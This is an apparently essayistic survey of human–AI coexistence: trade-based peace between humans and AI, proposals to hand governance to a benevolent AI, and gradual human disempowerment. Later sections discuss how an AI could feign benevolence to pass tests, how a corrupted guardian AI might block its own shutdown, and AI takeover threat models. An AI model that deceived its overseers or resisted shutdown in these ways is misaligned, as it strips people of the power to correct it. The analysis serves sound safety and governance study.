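This exceeds 5,000 only if deals lose less than 0.06 percent of their value from one round to the next. With one deal a day, that allows a discount of about 20 percent a year, which many investors would accept, but with one deal a year it requires almost perfect patience. Trade can therefore keep the peace only if deals are frequent, or large compared with what an attacker could seize.

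Salib and Goldstein support the argument with evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. These findings make it plausible that trade promotes peace among humans, but the groups in them needed many of the same things and could rarely destroy each other with little loss to themselves. Trade also failed to prevent war among the European powers in 1914.

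### What this means for living apart

If trade keeps the peace, complete separation removes a reason for peace. Humans and machines that left each other alone would both be choosing the "ignore" move in the original game, where either could gain by attacking. Salib and Goldstein's solution is continued trade, so it does not extend to a human domain that chooses autarky (economic self-sufficiency without outside trade).

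Even the prospect of separation could weaken the peace. In the formula above, a chance that trade will stop has the same effect as impatience. If that chance is greater than 1 in 1,667 in any round, future trade is worth less than a successful attack. Setting a date for the break would be worse because, as Salib and Goldstein note, the peaceful equilibrium exists only when the number of rounds is not fixed in advance. If both sides knew which round was last, neither would have any future trade to lose in that round, so each would attack. Expecting this, each would attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every round before that.

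Sales of land or minerals have a similar limit. They would give machines a reason to keep the peace until the machines had bought what they wanted, and people would then need something else to offer. People who hoped to live apart might therefore be safer leasing, or selling a little at a time, than making one large sale and closing the boundary.

Even without trade, humans and machines could have reason to keep the peace, because war destroys resources. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could then expect 40 percent from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. This would matter little to a machine society that could win with few losses.

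Distance could also make an attack less rewarding. If machines already had abundant energy and materials elsewhere, a one-sided attack might be worth less to them than the 3,000 they got from being left alone. If the same were true for humans, neither side would gain by attacking, and both could ignore each other. Salib and Goldstein's model does not prove that complete separation must fail, because the result depends on how much each side could gain from what the other holds.

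Their proposal also allows little political separation. They leave open whether AIs should vote, but oppose giving them rights to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their affairs private. AIs that could copy themselves freely might soon far outnumber humans, and AIs with full privacy could hide new abilities. AIs might also have to record what they use computing power for and give regulators copies of their internal settings. A machine society under these rules would own property and choose its customers, but under close human supervision.

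### What would humans sell?

Machines may eventually produce everything they need without us. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme would then fail, because AIs would gain more by taking human resources than by trading for them. They argue that machines could take longer to reach this point than most people expect. Robots may remain worse than humans at some delicate manual tasks, and AIs that learned from human writing might come to prefer that humans do certain kinds of work. Even if machines were better at everything, trade could continue through comparative advantage, provided that the machines' scarcest resource was not something people need to live.

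They also suggest laws to preserve the trade, such as a ban on AIs improving at certain tasks that AIs value and humans do better. The two scholars acknowledge that such laws would make both sides poorer than they could be. People would also have to enforce the laws against the AIs that stood to gain most from breaking them.

### Who would enforce the contract?

Courts and police are human institutions, and a machine society might grow strong enough to ignore them. Salib and Goldstein reply that a court needs only enough power to settle each small dispute. Both sides would support the courts as long as future trade was worth more than plunder. Clear laws would also help each side predict what the other would do, which matters when each would keep the peace if it trusted the other to do the same.

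Property would give AIs something to lose. A fine can deter an AI with savings, but not one that owns nothing and already expects its owner to delete it. Salib and Goldstein would use such penalties to stop AIs from buying weapons or political influence. They would set each penalty by how much the offence helped the AI gain power, because the offence might not have harmed anyone yet.

Humans could also deter machines from attacking by making sure they would lose more if they did. An emergency system that destroyed the world's capacity to make advanced AI chips would hurt machines badly but people only modestly, because most everyday computing uses other hardware. An off switch that worked only some of the time would also discourage an attack.

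None of this would restrain an AI that could defeat humanity and lose almost nothing by it. Salib and Goldstein say that if the first AIs considered for rights were in that position, granting or withholding rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." They think even a superintelligence might not be in that position if it could still gain from human labour. A machine society with its own mines and chip factories in space would have much less to gain, so their argument applies better to the first years of living alongside machines than to the distant future that Moravec described.

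Their model also treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another. A historical case they cite shows why this matters. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. The merchants' creditors could not recover their loans, and foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portugal. Hanson expects such damage to deter expropriation, but the Inquisition had considerable independence and used the assets to find more victims. The king and nobility could do little to stop it. One faction of machines could likewise profit from seizing human property while the rest of the machine economy bore the losses. To prevent this, the other machines would have to police their own side, as Moravec's companies do.

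### Where the law stands in 2026

Several US states have barred AI from legal personhood, the status that lets a corporation own property and make contracts in its own name. Idaho was the first, in 2022. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), an article in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, the Idaho bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Section 5-346 of the Idaho Code, reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, says that "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". Corporations and other legal entities that the state recognised before July 2022 keep their status.

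North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Utah's law, as Fox News describes it, prohibits courts and other government bodies from recognising AI, land, plants or bodies of water as legal persons. Accounts differ on whether Tennessee's bill has passed. The Regulatory Review listed it as pending in June 2026, while *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts it among four that have passed. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

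A bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*, would declare AI systems nonsentient and prohibit them from obtaining legal personhood. According to BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, it would also bar them from owning or controlling property and from serving as officers, directors or managers. Fox News reports that a Missouri bill would also bar AI systems from owning property or holding corporate roles.

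The sponsors' main concern is responsibility for harm. Cody Maynard, who introduced the Oklahoma bill, told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. In Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, he worries that the makers of self-driving cars could blame the technology for a crash. Legislators could address this concern and still let an AI own property, by keeping its maker liable for the harm it causes.

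In Idaho, an AI that worked in return for a promise of computing time could not sue if the other party broke the promise. A company could hold the computing time on the AI's behalf, but the company's owners could take it back. The Regulatory Review objects that laws like Idaho's permanently settle the question of AIs' legal status. A later legislature could repeal them, but repeal might come too late for Salib and Goldstein, who warn that legal change is slow and want AIs to have contract and property rights before AIs are strong enough to threaten humanity.

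## A human domain protected by a benevolent AI

Salib and Goldstein accept that contracts and property would not restrain an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing. Some writers conclude that people would then be safe only if the most powerful AI wanted them to be, and protected them from everyone else. Many of these writers recommend a handover, in which people let such an AI direct civilisation once they trust it. Nobody has built an AI of this kind, so the case for handover consists of arguments and scenarios.

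### Why people might want a protector

The essayist Scott Alexander defends handover in *Against Against Handover* (2026), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He rejects successionism, the belief that AIs should replace humans as rulers of Earth even if they kill people or override people's interests. "Handoverists", by contrast, put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs, whose goals match what people want from them, might serve those interests best if put in control. Alexander regards government as a service, like rubbish collection, and sees no reason to reserve it for humans if machines do it better.

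Alexander's argument for AI guardians begins with the danger of human rulers. A would-be tyrant in a democracy needs workers to run the economy and soldiers to follow orders, and both can refuse. Once AI replaces them, whoever commands the machines can seize power. If every order required approval from the president, the Speaker of the House and the military chiefs, they could still conspire. Alexander mentions a scheme in which 51 percent of voters would approve each order with private keys, but doubts that anyone would adopt it. The defenders of freedom would have to stop every attempt to seize power, because a single success would be enough to create a dictatorship.

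This is a good reason to want AI soldiers that refuse some orders, but it doesn't follow that AIs should also govern. Alexander describes five versions of handover, which differ in how much they give to AIs beyond soldiering.

### Alexander's five versions

In "Kemalist AI", elected humans make the laws, and AI soldiers are loyal to democracy instead of to any person. The name evidently refers to Turkey's army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. An AI army would also have to judge when an elected government had stopped being democratic, and nobody would have the force to overrule it. Alexander says societies already rely on their soldiers' beliefs in this way, though he concedes that the AI version would be more final.

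The scenario in "President Claude" requires only a constitutional amendment that lets an AI stand for president. Alexander imagines a 2028 election between four human politicians and a perfectly aligned future version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. This Claude cannot lie, wants nothing for itself and consults people wiser than it is. Alexander expects many readers to resist by supposing that Claude will turn out to be evil, and asks them to accept the example as given. Real voters could not simply accept the description, because they would not know whether it was true. They could still vote the AI out if elections continued and the AI respected the result.

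In the "Parliament of Angels", each citizen trains an AI on their political opinions, perhaps by writing essays or answering a questionnaire. The AI then negotiates with everyone else's AIs and votes as its owner would with more knowledge and time. Alexander illustrates voters' lack of knowledge and time with a California ballot measure called the End Homelessness Act, which spends one cent on homelessness and $10 billion on its sponsors. An AI delegate would read the whole measure before voting. Citizens could override their delegates, but when a delegate voted against its owner's current opinion, the owner would have to either trust it or overrule it without having studied the question.

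The fourth version listed in Parekh's newsletter article *AI: 'Handoverism'* (2026) is the "Night Watchman". It shares its name with an alignment researcher's proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The researcher borrows the term from political theory, in which a night-watchman state protects people from violence and theft and does little else. The AI would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences that might break the peace. States would handle everything else, including ordinary crime. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the AI would warn Russia that the attack would fail. If Russia went ahead, the AI would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone.

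This watchman would also stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early. The researcher compares such claims to a hypothetical treaty of 1700 in which England traded its share of Canada for the whole galaxy beyond Earth. Nobody at the time would have known what they were signing away, and the signers could not have spoken for later generations.

Alexander calls the fifth version "God". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as saying he would rather let a godlike AI choose a direction for itself and humanity, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. They would then ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. Teslo, a scientist and writer who objects that such futures leave little room for self-determination, believes Alexander favours this version.

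Kemalist AI, President Claude and the Parliament of Angels put AIs inside human government, so they do not create a separate human domain. Under these arrangements, people would keep much of their collective agency, at least formally. The Night Watchman comes closest to a protected human domain, because existing states keep their territory and laws. It also preserves some long-run agency by leaving space unclaimed while people decide what to do with it. With "God", people have a domain only if the AI chooses to give them one.

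A commenter on the night-watchman proposal pointed out that gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many small replacements by AI, could continue under it. Enforced peace might make this easier to prevent, because states would be under less pressure to compete economically. Another commenter asked what would happen when negotiations broke down, since countries now treat war as the last resort. They could fall back on existing property rights on Earth, but no one has such rights over the asteroids.

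### Tegmark's guardians

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark describes several worlds in which one superintelligence has enough power to decide what becomes of people. Three of them show how differently humans could live under such an AI:

| AI | What humans can do | What the AI prevents or withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Protector god | Run their lives and governments, with a feeling of being in control | Some disasters, and technology that would reveal its existence |
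| Gatekeeper | Govern themselves well or badly, using machines less capable than superintelligence | The creation of another superintelligence |
| Zookeeper | Live with their basic needs met, in conditions the AI chooses | Whatever does not suit its reasons for keeping them |

The gatekeeper leaves people the most collective agency, because it has only one task. It does not stop wars, and it holds back technology for as long as it lasts. The night-watchman proposal is meant to avoid this limit on technology by having the watchman improve itself, so that it can safely permit more powerful AIs beneath it. Even a gatekeeper might influence what people think. Tegmark suggests it could begin by spreading ideas that discourage them from building a rival.

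The protector god tries to make people happy while hiding so well that many doubt it exists. It has to tolerate some suffering it could prevent, because intervening too often would reveal it. Its subjects might hold elections and argue about policy without knowing which results it had arranged. As in Bernal's human zoo, they would feel that they had collective agency but could not check whether they did.

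In Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, an AI keeps some humans much as people keep pandas. The humans know they are captives and resent it. The AI guarantees the species' survival but isn't benevolent in any useful sense, so a promise of survival alone would be a poor basis for handing control to an AI.

### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes how governments could gain time before anyone had to trust a superintelligence. The project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

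The plan depends on a joint system for regulating AI. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the US government finds it cannot control events while the race with China continues. If America slowed down alone, China would carry on. Programmable Mutter's sceptical essay *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* says the scenario includes "mutual assured compute destruction", a phrase modelled on nuclear deterrence.

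In the scenario, people become very rich before superintelligence exists. According to a footnote quoted by a reader of the project's announcement, the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, helped by a "Citizen's Dividend" and a roughly stable population. The figure comes from the project's own economic model and is very uncertain. If it is roughly right, people would not need to hand civilisation over to AIs to become comfortable. The case for a handover would have to rest on security, or on the belief that AIs would make wiser decisions.

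Two critics describe the outcome differently. Teslo calls *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover, while Programmable Mutter describes a future in which men and women have "gods as servants". Humans would lose their long-run agency if the machines set the direction of civilisation. They could keep it if the machines only obeyed, but they would again face Alexander's problem of who gives the orders.

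Programmable Mutter also notes that *AI 2040* and the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, make roughly the same predictions about how powerful AI becomes. They differ in how well the AIs' goals match human ones. The delay therefore has to produce reliable alignment, and ten more years of research would give researchers a chance to achieve this, but no guarantee.

The politics of the delay are also doubtful. Alexander says that in the scenario America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally. A commenter on the announcement objected that it assumes American leaders will accept the AI safety movement's worldview by 2028. The commenter also thought a government that believed in superintelligence would probably take over the AI companies, a possibility missing from the scenario. The officials in charge of the companies could then choose the values of the AI that everyone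 else was later asked to trust.

### What to check before a handover

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, lists what people should look for before they let AIs make most critical decisions:

- strong evidence that the AIs are not hiding plans of their own;
- skill at moral philosophy, which professional philosophers could help to judge;
- willingness to change their values in response to good arguments;
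- preferences that otherwise stay consistent over time;
- enough intelligence for the decisions they would take over;
- a record of good decisions at lower stakes, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make major decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that AIs could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and quick enough to deal with rapidly changing technology. By the essay's estimates, a future that humans continue to run would be worth less than a tenth of one based on a compromise between reasonable moral views, which would itself be worth less than a tenth of the best possible future. Human control would therefore forfeit more than 99 percent of the achievable value. These numbers are guesses, and they depend on counting the welfare of huge numbers of future minds, many of them digital. Someone who cares mainly about whether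 people on Earth can govern themselves would find them much less persuasive.

To reassure such people, the essay suggests a form of separation in which human values could govern the nearby region of space while AIs use distant regions to produce as much value as possible. The AIs would give up very little, since the Sun is one of billions of stars in our galaxy.

But this bargain conflicts with the condition that the AIs remain willing to change their values. After enough reflection, they might decide that the matter near Earth should support more and happier minds. Humans could rely on the agreement only if the AIs kept it even after deciding it was a moral mistake. People would need to lock in that commitment in advance, a small case of the moral lock-in Bentham's Bulldog wants to avoid.

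The essay also suggests a more gradual route of giving digital minds economic and political rights. Because they could be so numerous, they would eventually make nearly all the decisions. Salib and Goldstein proposed only private rights and left open whether AIs should vote. If AIs did vote, humans could lose their collective agency through lawful elections, unless a constitution protected the human domain from the majority.

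### What AI developers say about handover

In November 2026, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people at Anthropic thought humans should let a superintelligence make some decisions for them, and that top AI executives were resisting this idea. The report, quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, also mentions an old Anthropic slide that came out in a court case and described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

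Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied wanting this in a reply that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Being Against Handoverism*. Amodei called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He compared the argument for it to the ancient claim that autocrats decide better or faster than democracies, and said that even if the claim were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. This contradicts Alexander's idea of government as a service, in which the quality of the results matters most. Unlike governing, particular tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug are ones Amodei is often happy to leave to AI. But he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build one new frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

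Obsolete replies that a democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build such machines at all, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone else. Amodei told CBS that he could imagine several elected governments jointly overseeing the technology, but that arranging this would take years.

Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, also disowns handover, according to *Being Against Handoverism*. He was responding to policy writer Dean Ball, who argued in Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus* that much of the industry tacitly expects human primacy to end. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, thinks humans should stay in control with the help of AI monitors. In his plan, aligned AIs would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. This would need a limit on the pace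 of progress, and he does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

Other developers are more accepting. According to Parekh, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Parekh also reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them, hold some version of handoverism. Teslo's estimate is an impression from conversations, not a survey result, and she had been in San Francisco for only about three weeks.

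Developers who oppose handover might still end up with one. *Being Against Handoverism* quotes a post by an OpenAI employee who writes as roon, saying that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but the organisations giving more of themselves to machines have been the most successful. Mowshowitz himself thinks the companies have no workable alternative to handover if they build superintelligence.

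### Could anyone know that the AI was benevolent?

The case for handover requires people to establish that an AI is benevolent before they lose the power to stop it. Good behaviour is the most obvious evidence, but it cannot always tell a benevolent AI from one that is pretending. Bayes' rule shows how much each test should change people's minds:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance that a benevolent AI passes ÷ chance that a pretender passes)

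Suppose people start with odds of 9 to 1 that the AI is benevolent. If an AI that was only pretending would fail one test in a thousand, then 5,000 independent tests without a failure would raise the odds to about 1,300 to 1. If it would pass every test, the odds would still be 9 to 1 after a million. Testing works well against careless deceivers, but a superintelligent one would probably be careful enough to pass.

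Bentham's Bulldog would therefore look for friendly behaviour in important situations where the AI could misbehave. Running a company gives it some chances to do so, but people could still sue the company or switch off the AI, so an AI that was feigning friendliness until a better chance came would behave well there too. Nobody can safely test how an AI behaves when it has a real chance to seize the world, because giving it that chance would already mean handing over control.

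The essay's other suggestion is interpretability, which means working out an AI's motives from its internal workings. This could distinguish a benevolent AI from one that is pretending, even if they behave the same way, since they should differ internally. Researchers could test their methods on models deliberately trained to hide a goal. But a method that found those goals might still miss the motives of a far more capable AI, especially motives that nobody deliberately trained into it.

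Under the night-watchman proposal, the major powers would agree on a written list of duties for an AI and then inspect its training for hidden instructions. The proposal's author thinks it realistic to hope for something about half as good. The inspection could assure China and America that neither had cheated, which might be enough for a treaty. But even if both countries had trained the AI honestly, it might not want what the list describes.

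In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) doubts that perfect benevolence is possible. He argues that every person and every society is a coalition of conflicting wills, so no single power can be trusted to act for all of them. In his view, a permanent peace would have permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. His objection applies most strongly to "God", which has to decide what is good for everyone. A night watchman needs to know much less, but it would still have to take sides over Taiwan, where even the proposal says an exception for China might be necessary.

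A benevolent AI would also have to stay benevolent, even if it redesigned itself many times. If each redesign carried an independent 0.1 percent risk of corrupting its values, they would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 redesigns. For a 95 percent chance, the risk would have to be about 1 in 19,500 per redesign. Alexander's warning about human dictators applies to AI guardians as well, because one failure could be permanent.

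The risk from each redesign might fall as the AI became wiser. If it were 1 percent for the first redesign and halved each time after that, the total risk would stay below 2 percent however many redesigns followed. A lasting guardian is therefore possible in principle, but it would depend on the first version caring enough about its values to protect them, which people would already have had to verify.

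Several guardians could watch one another. Options in the night-watchman proposal include dividing the work between systems or having American and Chinese watchmen oversee each other's countries. Suppose any two of three guardians can overrule the third, and each has a 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least two guardians are flawed is 2.8 percent. If all three learned from the same data by the same methods, one flaw might affect them all, and the chance could be close to 10 percent. The same problem weakens Alexander's comparison with human soldiers, because a general planning a coup has to win over thousands of people with different upbringings, while thousands of copies of one AI might all make the same mistake.

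Defenders of handover can fairly reply that nobody verifies a president's motives either. Voters take that risk because presidents leave office, grow old and depend on other people to carry out their orders. The night watchman has a similar formal safeguard, because a consensus of the major powers could amend its duties or retire it. But it would also be responsible for blocking unauthorised attempts to shut it down, so a corrupted watchman could treat the powers' decision as unauthorised and block it.

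People could insist on keeping a separate way to disable the guardian. Without one, they would be dominated, however well it treated them. But a switch that could stop a superintelligence would be an obvious target for a would-be dictator, and the people guarding it would hold the same power that Alexander wanted to take away from humans.

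## Losing influence without being attacked

People could also lose control over the direction of civilisation without handing it to a guardian or being attacked by machines. On this view, companies, governments and audiences gradually replace people with AI, each for ordinary reasons, until institutions that used to depend on people can run without them. Humans and machines separate only at the end, when machines deal mostly with one another and people live on whatever is left. This is a theory about incentives, and no society has yet gone through the whole process.

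*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues (2025), gives the fullest statement of this idea. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, as a position paper, meaning one that argues for a view.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want. People influence these systems partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems cannot run without them. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

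| What institutions need | How the need gives people influence | What could replace people |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Workers can strike, resign or join a rival | AI systems and robots |
| Taxes | A state collects more from people who are healthy, educated and willing to pay | Taxes on machine firms |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse to fire on a crowd | Autonomous weapons and surveillance |
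| Consent | Officials can delay orders, and citizens can ignore laws | Automated administration |
| Attention | Ideas and customs spread only if people repeat them | AI that writes, recommends and converses |

Dean Ball makes the political half of this argument in *These Parchment Barriers*, the first post on a blog he runs at OpenAI. Like Alexander, he points out that rulers have needed soldiers, who could refuse orders, and he adds that they have also needed taxpayers. If machines can supply both the force and the revenue, he writes, the people may have little or no bargaining power.

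According to Kulveit and colleagues, replacing people also weakens deliberate control. Someone who loses a wage has less to spend, so companies respond less to what that person wants. AI would also be better at pursuing the bad incentives that institutions already have. A company that profits from keeping people on their screens, for example, could do so more effectively. Nobody has to intend the overall result. A manager automates a department to match a competitor's prices, and a student who expects the same to happen in medicine decides against ten years of training. The next employer choosing between people and machines then has fewer skilled people to consider.

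### A state that lives on machine firms

Suppose a country has 10 million adults who each pay $10,000 a year in tax, and companies that pay another $10 billion in total. The treasury collects $110 billion, about nine-tenths of it from people. A general strike that stopped their tax payments for a month would cost the treasury about $8 billion, or more than 7 percent of the year's revenue. Schools raise future earnings and therefore future taxes, so a finance minister has a reason to fund them even without caring about children.

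Thirty years later, machine firms do most of the work. They pay $380 billion in tax, while the whole population pays $20 billion. The government gives every adult a dividend of $15,000 a year, and many people live better than their parents did. But the same strike would now cost the treasury only $1.7 billion, about 0.4 percent of its revenue. If the firms moved a tenth of their taxable business abroad, the treasury would lose $38 billion, almost twice what the population pays. Ministers would therefore listen carefully when the firms asked for land, water and electricity. Schools no longer pay for themselves, and the dividend takes more than a third of the budget.

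The country still holds elections, and voters can choose a party that defends the dividend. If a government postponed an election, though, voters would have little power to stop it. Thirty years earlier, workers, taxpayers and soldiers could each have made that very difficult, but now the government's revenue would keep arriving and automated police would follow its orders.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and often answer less to their citizens. In Kuwait, one of Moravec's models for humanity's retirement, the emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024. Norway, by contrast, was a stable democracy before it found large amounts of oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still staff their own economy, army and civil service, so their experience tests only what happens when a state stops depending on its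 citizens for taxes.

### How one loss speeds another

When people lose influence in one system, they can lose it in others too. Machine firms can spend their profits on lobbying, and friendlier laws let them automate more. If AI produces and selects most of what people read, it can also change what voters ask for. Even a remedy can make people more dependent. The dividend in the example replaces lost wages, but it makes people rely on the state for income as the state stops needing them.

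A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of these links. Let *e* be the influence that people lose directly when firms automate, *E* their total loss in the economy and *S* their loss in the state. Each point lost in the state costs *a* points in the economy, and each point lost in the economy costs *b* points in the state:

*E* = *e* + *aS* and *S* = *bE*, so *E* = *e* ÷ (1 − *ab*)

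If people directly lose 10 out of 100 points of influence in the economy and both links, *a* and *b*, are 0.5, their total losses are about 13 points in the economy and 7 in the state. If both links are 0.9, the losses are about 53 and 47. Once *ab* reaches 1, losses in each keep causing losses in the other until people have no influence left.

The link from the economy to the state could also be negative, because people who lose their jobs may elect a government that protects them. With *a* at 0.5 and *b* at −0.5, the loss in the economy shrinks from 10 points to 8. Several democracies expanded welfare after the mass unemployment of the 1930s, although their governments still needed those voters as workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect the losses to reinforce one another, but their prediction of a permanent loss depends on how strong that effect is, which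 nobody has measured.

### Ball's company without people

Ball reached a similar conclusion by considering a single company. In a Harvard lecture on 22 October 2026, published the following month as *The Silent Consensus*, he asked his audience to imagine a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and manufacture the goods. It outperforms rivals whose employees work alongside AI, so human involvement only slows it down. Its managers and owners then have a strong incentive to give up control.

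Suppose two such companies bid for the same contracts, and one waits overnight for a director's signature while the other answers in seconds. The slower company loses every customer who cannot wait, and its shareholders start to question whether the signature is necessary. Ball argues that if competition has this effect throughout the economy, people give up their primacy over commerce, and markets may eventually serve the demands of machines at least as much as those of people.

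The last step requires more than absent managers. A company that pays all its profits to human shareholders still serves human demand, because those shareholders decide what to buy with the money. Machine demand would overtake human demand if the companies reinvested most of their earnings in chips, power stations and one another's services, or if AIs came to own the companies. Owners who had stopped following the business might not notice the reinvestment.

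Ball accepts that people might benefit enormously if the machines cared about them. He still rejects the outcome because people would live comfortably but have no say in where the world was going. He also accepts that no single "we" controls the world today, but replies that no other species seriously challenges humanity's collective position.

His remedies could also reduce human agency. Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of the lecture, says he would stop building some kinds of AI, restrict knowledge of the technology to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. The article objects that a government-backed monopoly would then hold the power. Humans would still be in charge, but most of them might have no more collective agency than they would under the machines.

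### Why a late separation would leave people weak

People choose a deliberate handover of the kind Scott Alexander defends, so they can test the AI first, argue about the terms and reserve a territory for themselves. In a conquest, they at least know they have an enemy. Gradual disempowerment may happen without any decision people could contest or attack they could resist, and it does not require any AI to be hostile or superintelligent.

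Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable, even rich, but no longer have much say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get what they need to live, for example because machine industry outbids them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could become absolute just because machine industry kept growing, without any change in how machines regard people.

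A human domain that formed late in this process would have little bargaining power, because that depends largely on what the other side would lose if talks failed. While people do half the essential work, they can ask for good farmland, a guaranteed water supply and the right to inspect factories near the boundary. Once they do almost none, a machine society would lose very little by refusing. The people might lose their income, medicine and power supply, and like the crowds in Campbell's story, might have forgotten how to provide these for themselves.

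People who had lost influence would still have some assets, including old property titles, the vote and any regard for humans that developers had managed to train into the machines. Salib and Goldstein's plan for peace would help them only if they also had something to sell. If people negotiated a domain before they needed it, they would therefore start with better land and stronger guarantees, but comfortable voters would have little reason to demand one.

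### Could voters and owners refuse?

Some doubt that people would let the process go this far. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that compares AI with electricity and the internet, expects the large economic effects to take decades. It predicts that people and organisations will keep control of AI, and that controlling it will make up a growing share of human work. If so, institutions would still need people, and those supervising AI could strike as other workers can. The essay does not claim to know what would happen after those decades.

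Gradual scenarios also depend on continued technical progress, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies as an assumption in several of them. If AI stopped improving while some essential jobs still required humans, the people doing those jobs would keep a great deal of leverage.

Dario Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI developers can choose differently even if progress continues, and that the size of the risks depends on their choices and those of the societies that govern them. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

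Kulveit and colleagues answer that people who resist the pressure to automate will eventually be replaced by those who do not. Zvi Mowshowitz applies a similar argument to Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, saying that the company's race towards superintelligence induces others to race too. So even if one company sincerely holds back, this may change little.

Collective refusal is more promising. If the law required every company to wait for a director's signature, the careful company in the earlier example would lose nothing to its domestic rivals. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI-generated revenue. Foreign competitors could still ignore such rules, so governments would also need treaties. They would have to act while voters could still force them to, which may be before most voters have lost anything.

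### Could aligned AI speak for people?

Another reply is that AIs could look after people's interests by serving them faithfully, as the delegates do in Alexander's "Parliament of Angels". Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates among their possible remedies, but do not think that aligning each system with its user or developer is enough. An AI that faithfully serves an employer may recommend replacing the staff. If a thousand employers get the same advice and follow it, workers lose influence even though every system did what its user asked.

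AI delegates would help people notice their loss of influence and negotiate against it. A citizen's delegate could find allies and explain what an automation law would do in ten years. But good representation wouldn't restore people's power to withhold labour or taxes. In the country that gets most of its revenue from machine firms, even an excellent advocate could only threaten a strike that would cut revenue by 0.4 percent. Delegates would therefore be most useful early, when they could help people write protections that don't depend on people being economically useful.

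### Could wealth replace work?

People might also keep their influence as owners. Hanson's retirees live on investments, and an owner can vote at shareholder meetings, fund a political party or refuse to sell. How long this influence lasts depends on how fast human wealth grows compared with other wealth. Suppose people own 90 percent of all assets and their holdings grow by 5 percent a year after spending, while the rest, which machines control and continually reinvest, grows by 10 percent. After a century, people would be about 130 times richer but own only 8 percent of the total.

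If people held shares in the fastest-growing companies and reinvested as much as the machines did, their share of wealth need not fall, but they would depend on their property rights to keep it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the economy and the state are linked. Owners rely on courts and police to protect their property, and a state that no longer needs people has less reason to defend them against expropriation. However, Salib and Goldstein's argument suggests that machines that owned property would want reliable courts too. Wealth therefore seems a better defence if machines need the same property law as humans than if they can write a separate one.

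The journalist Ezra Klein asks whether wealth would make up for lost influence in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the Bulgarian translation of a New York Times essay. He imagines a button that would irreversibly make Americans richer than ever while China overtook them so completely that they could barely follow events at the frontier of science and politics. Klein is sceptical about a future without jobs, but he finds it much easier to imagine people gradually losing control and understanding of public life to machines.

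### A measured sign inside one company

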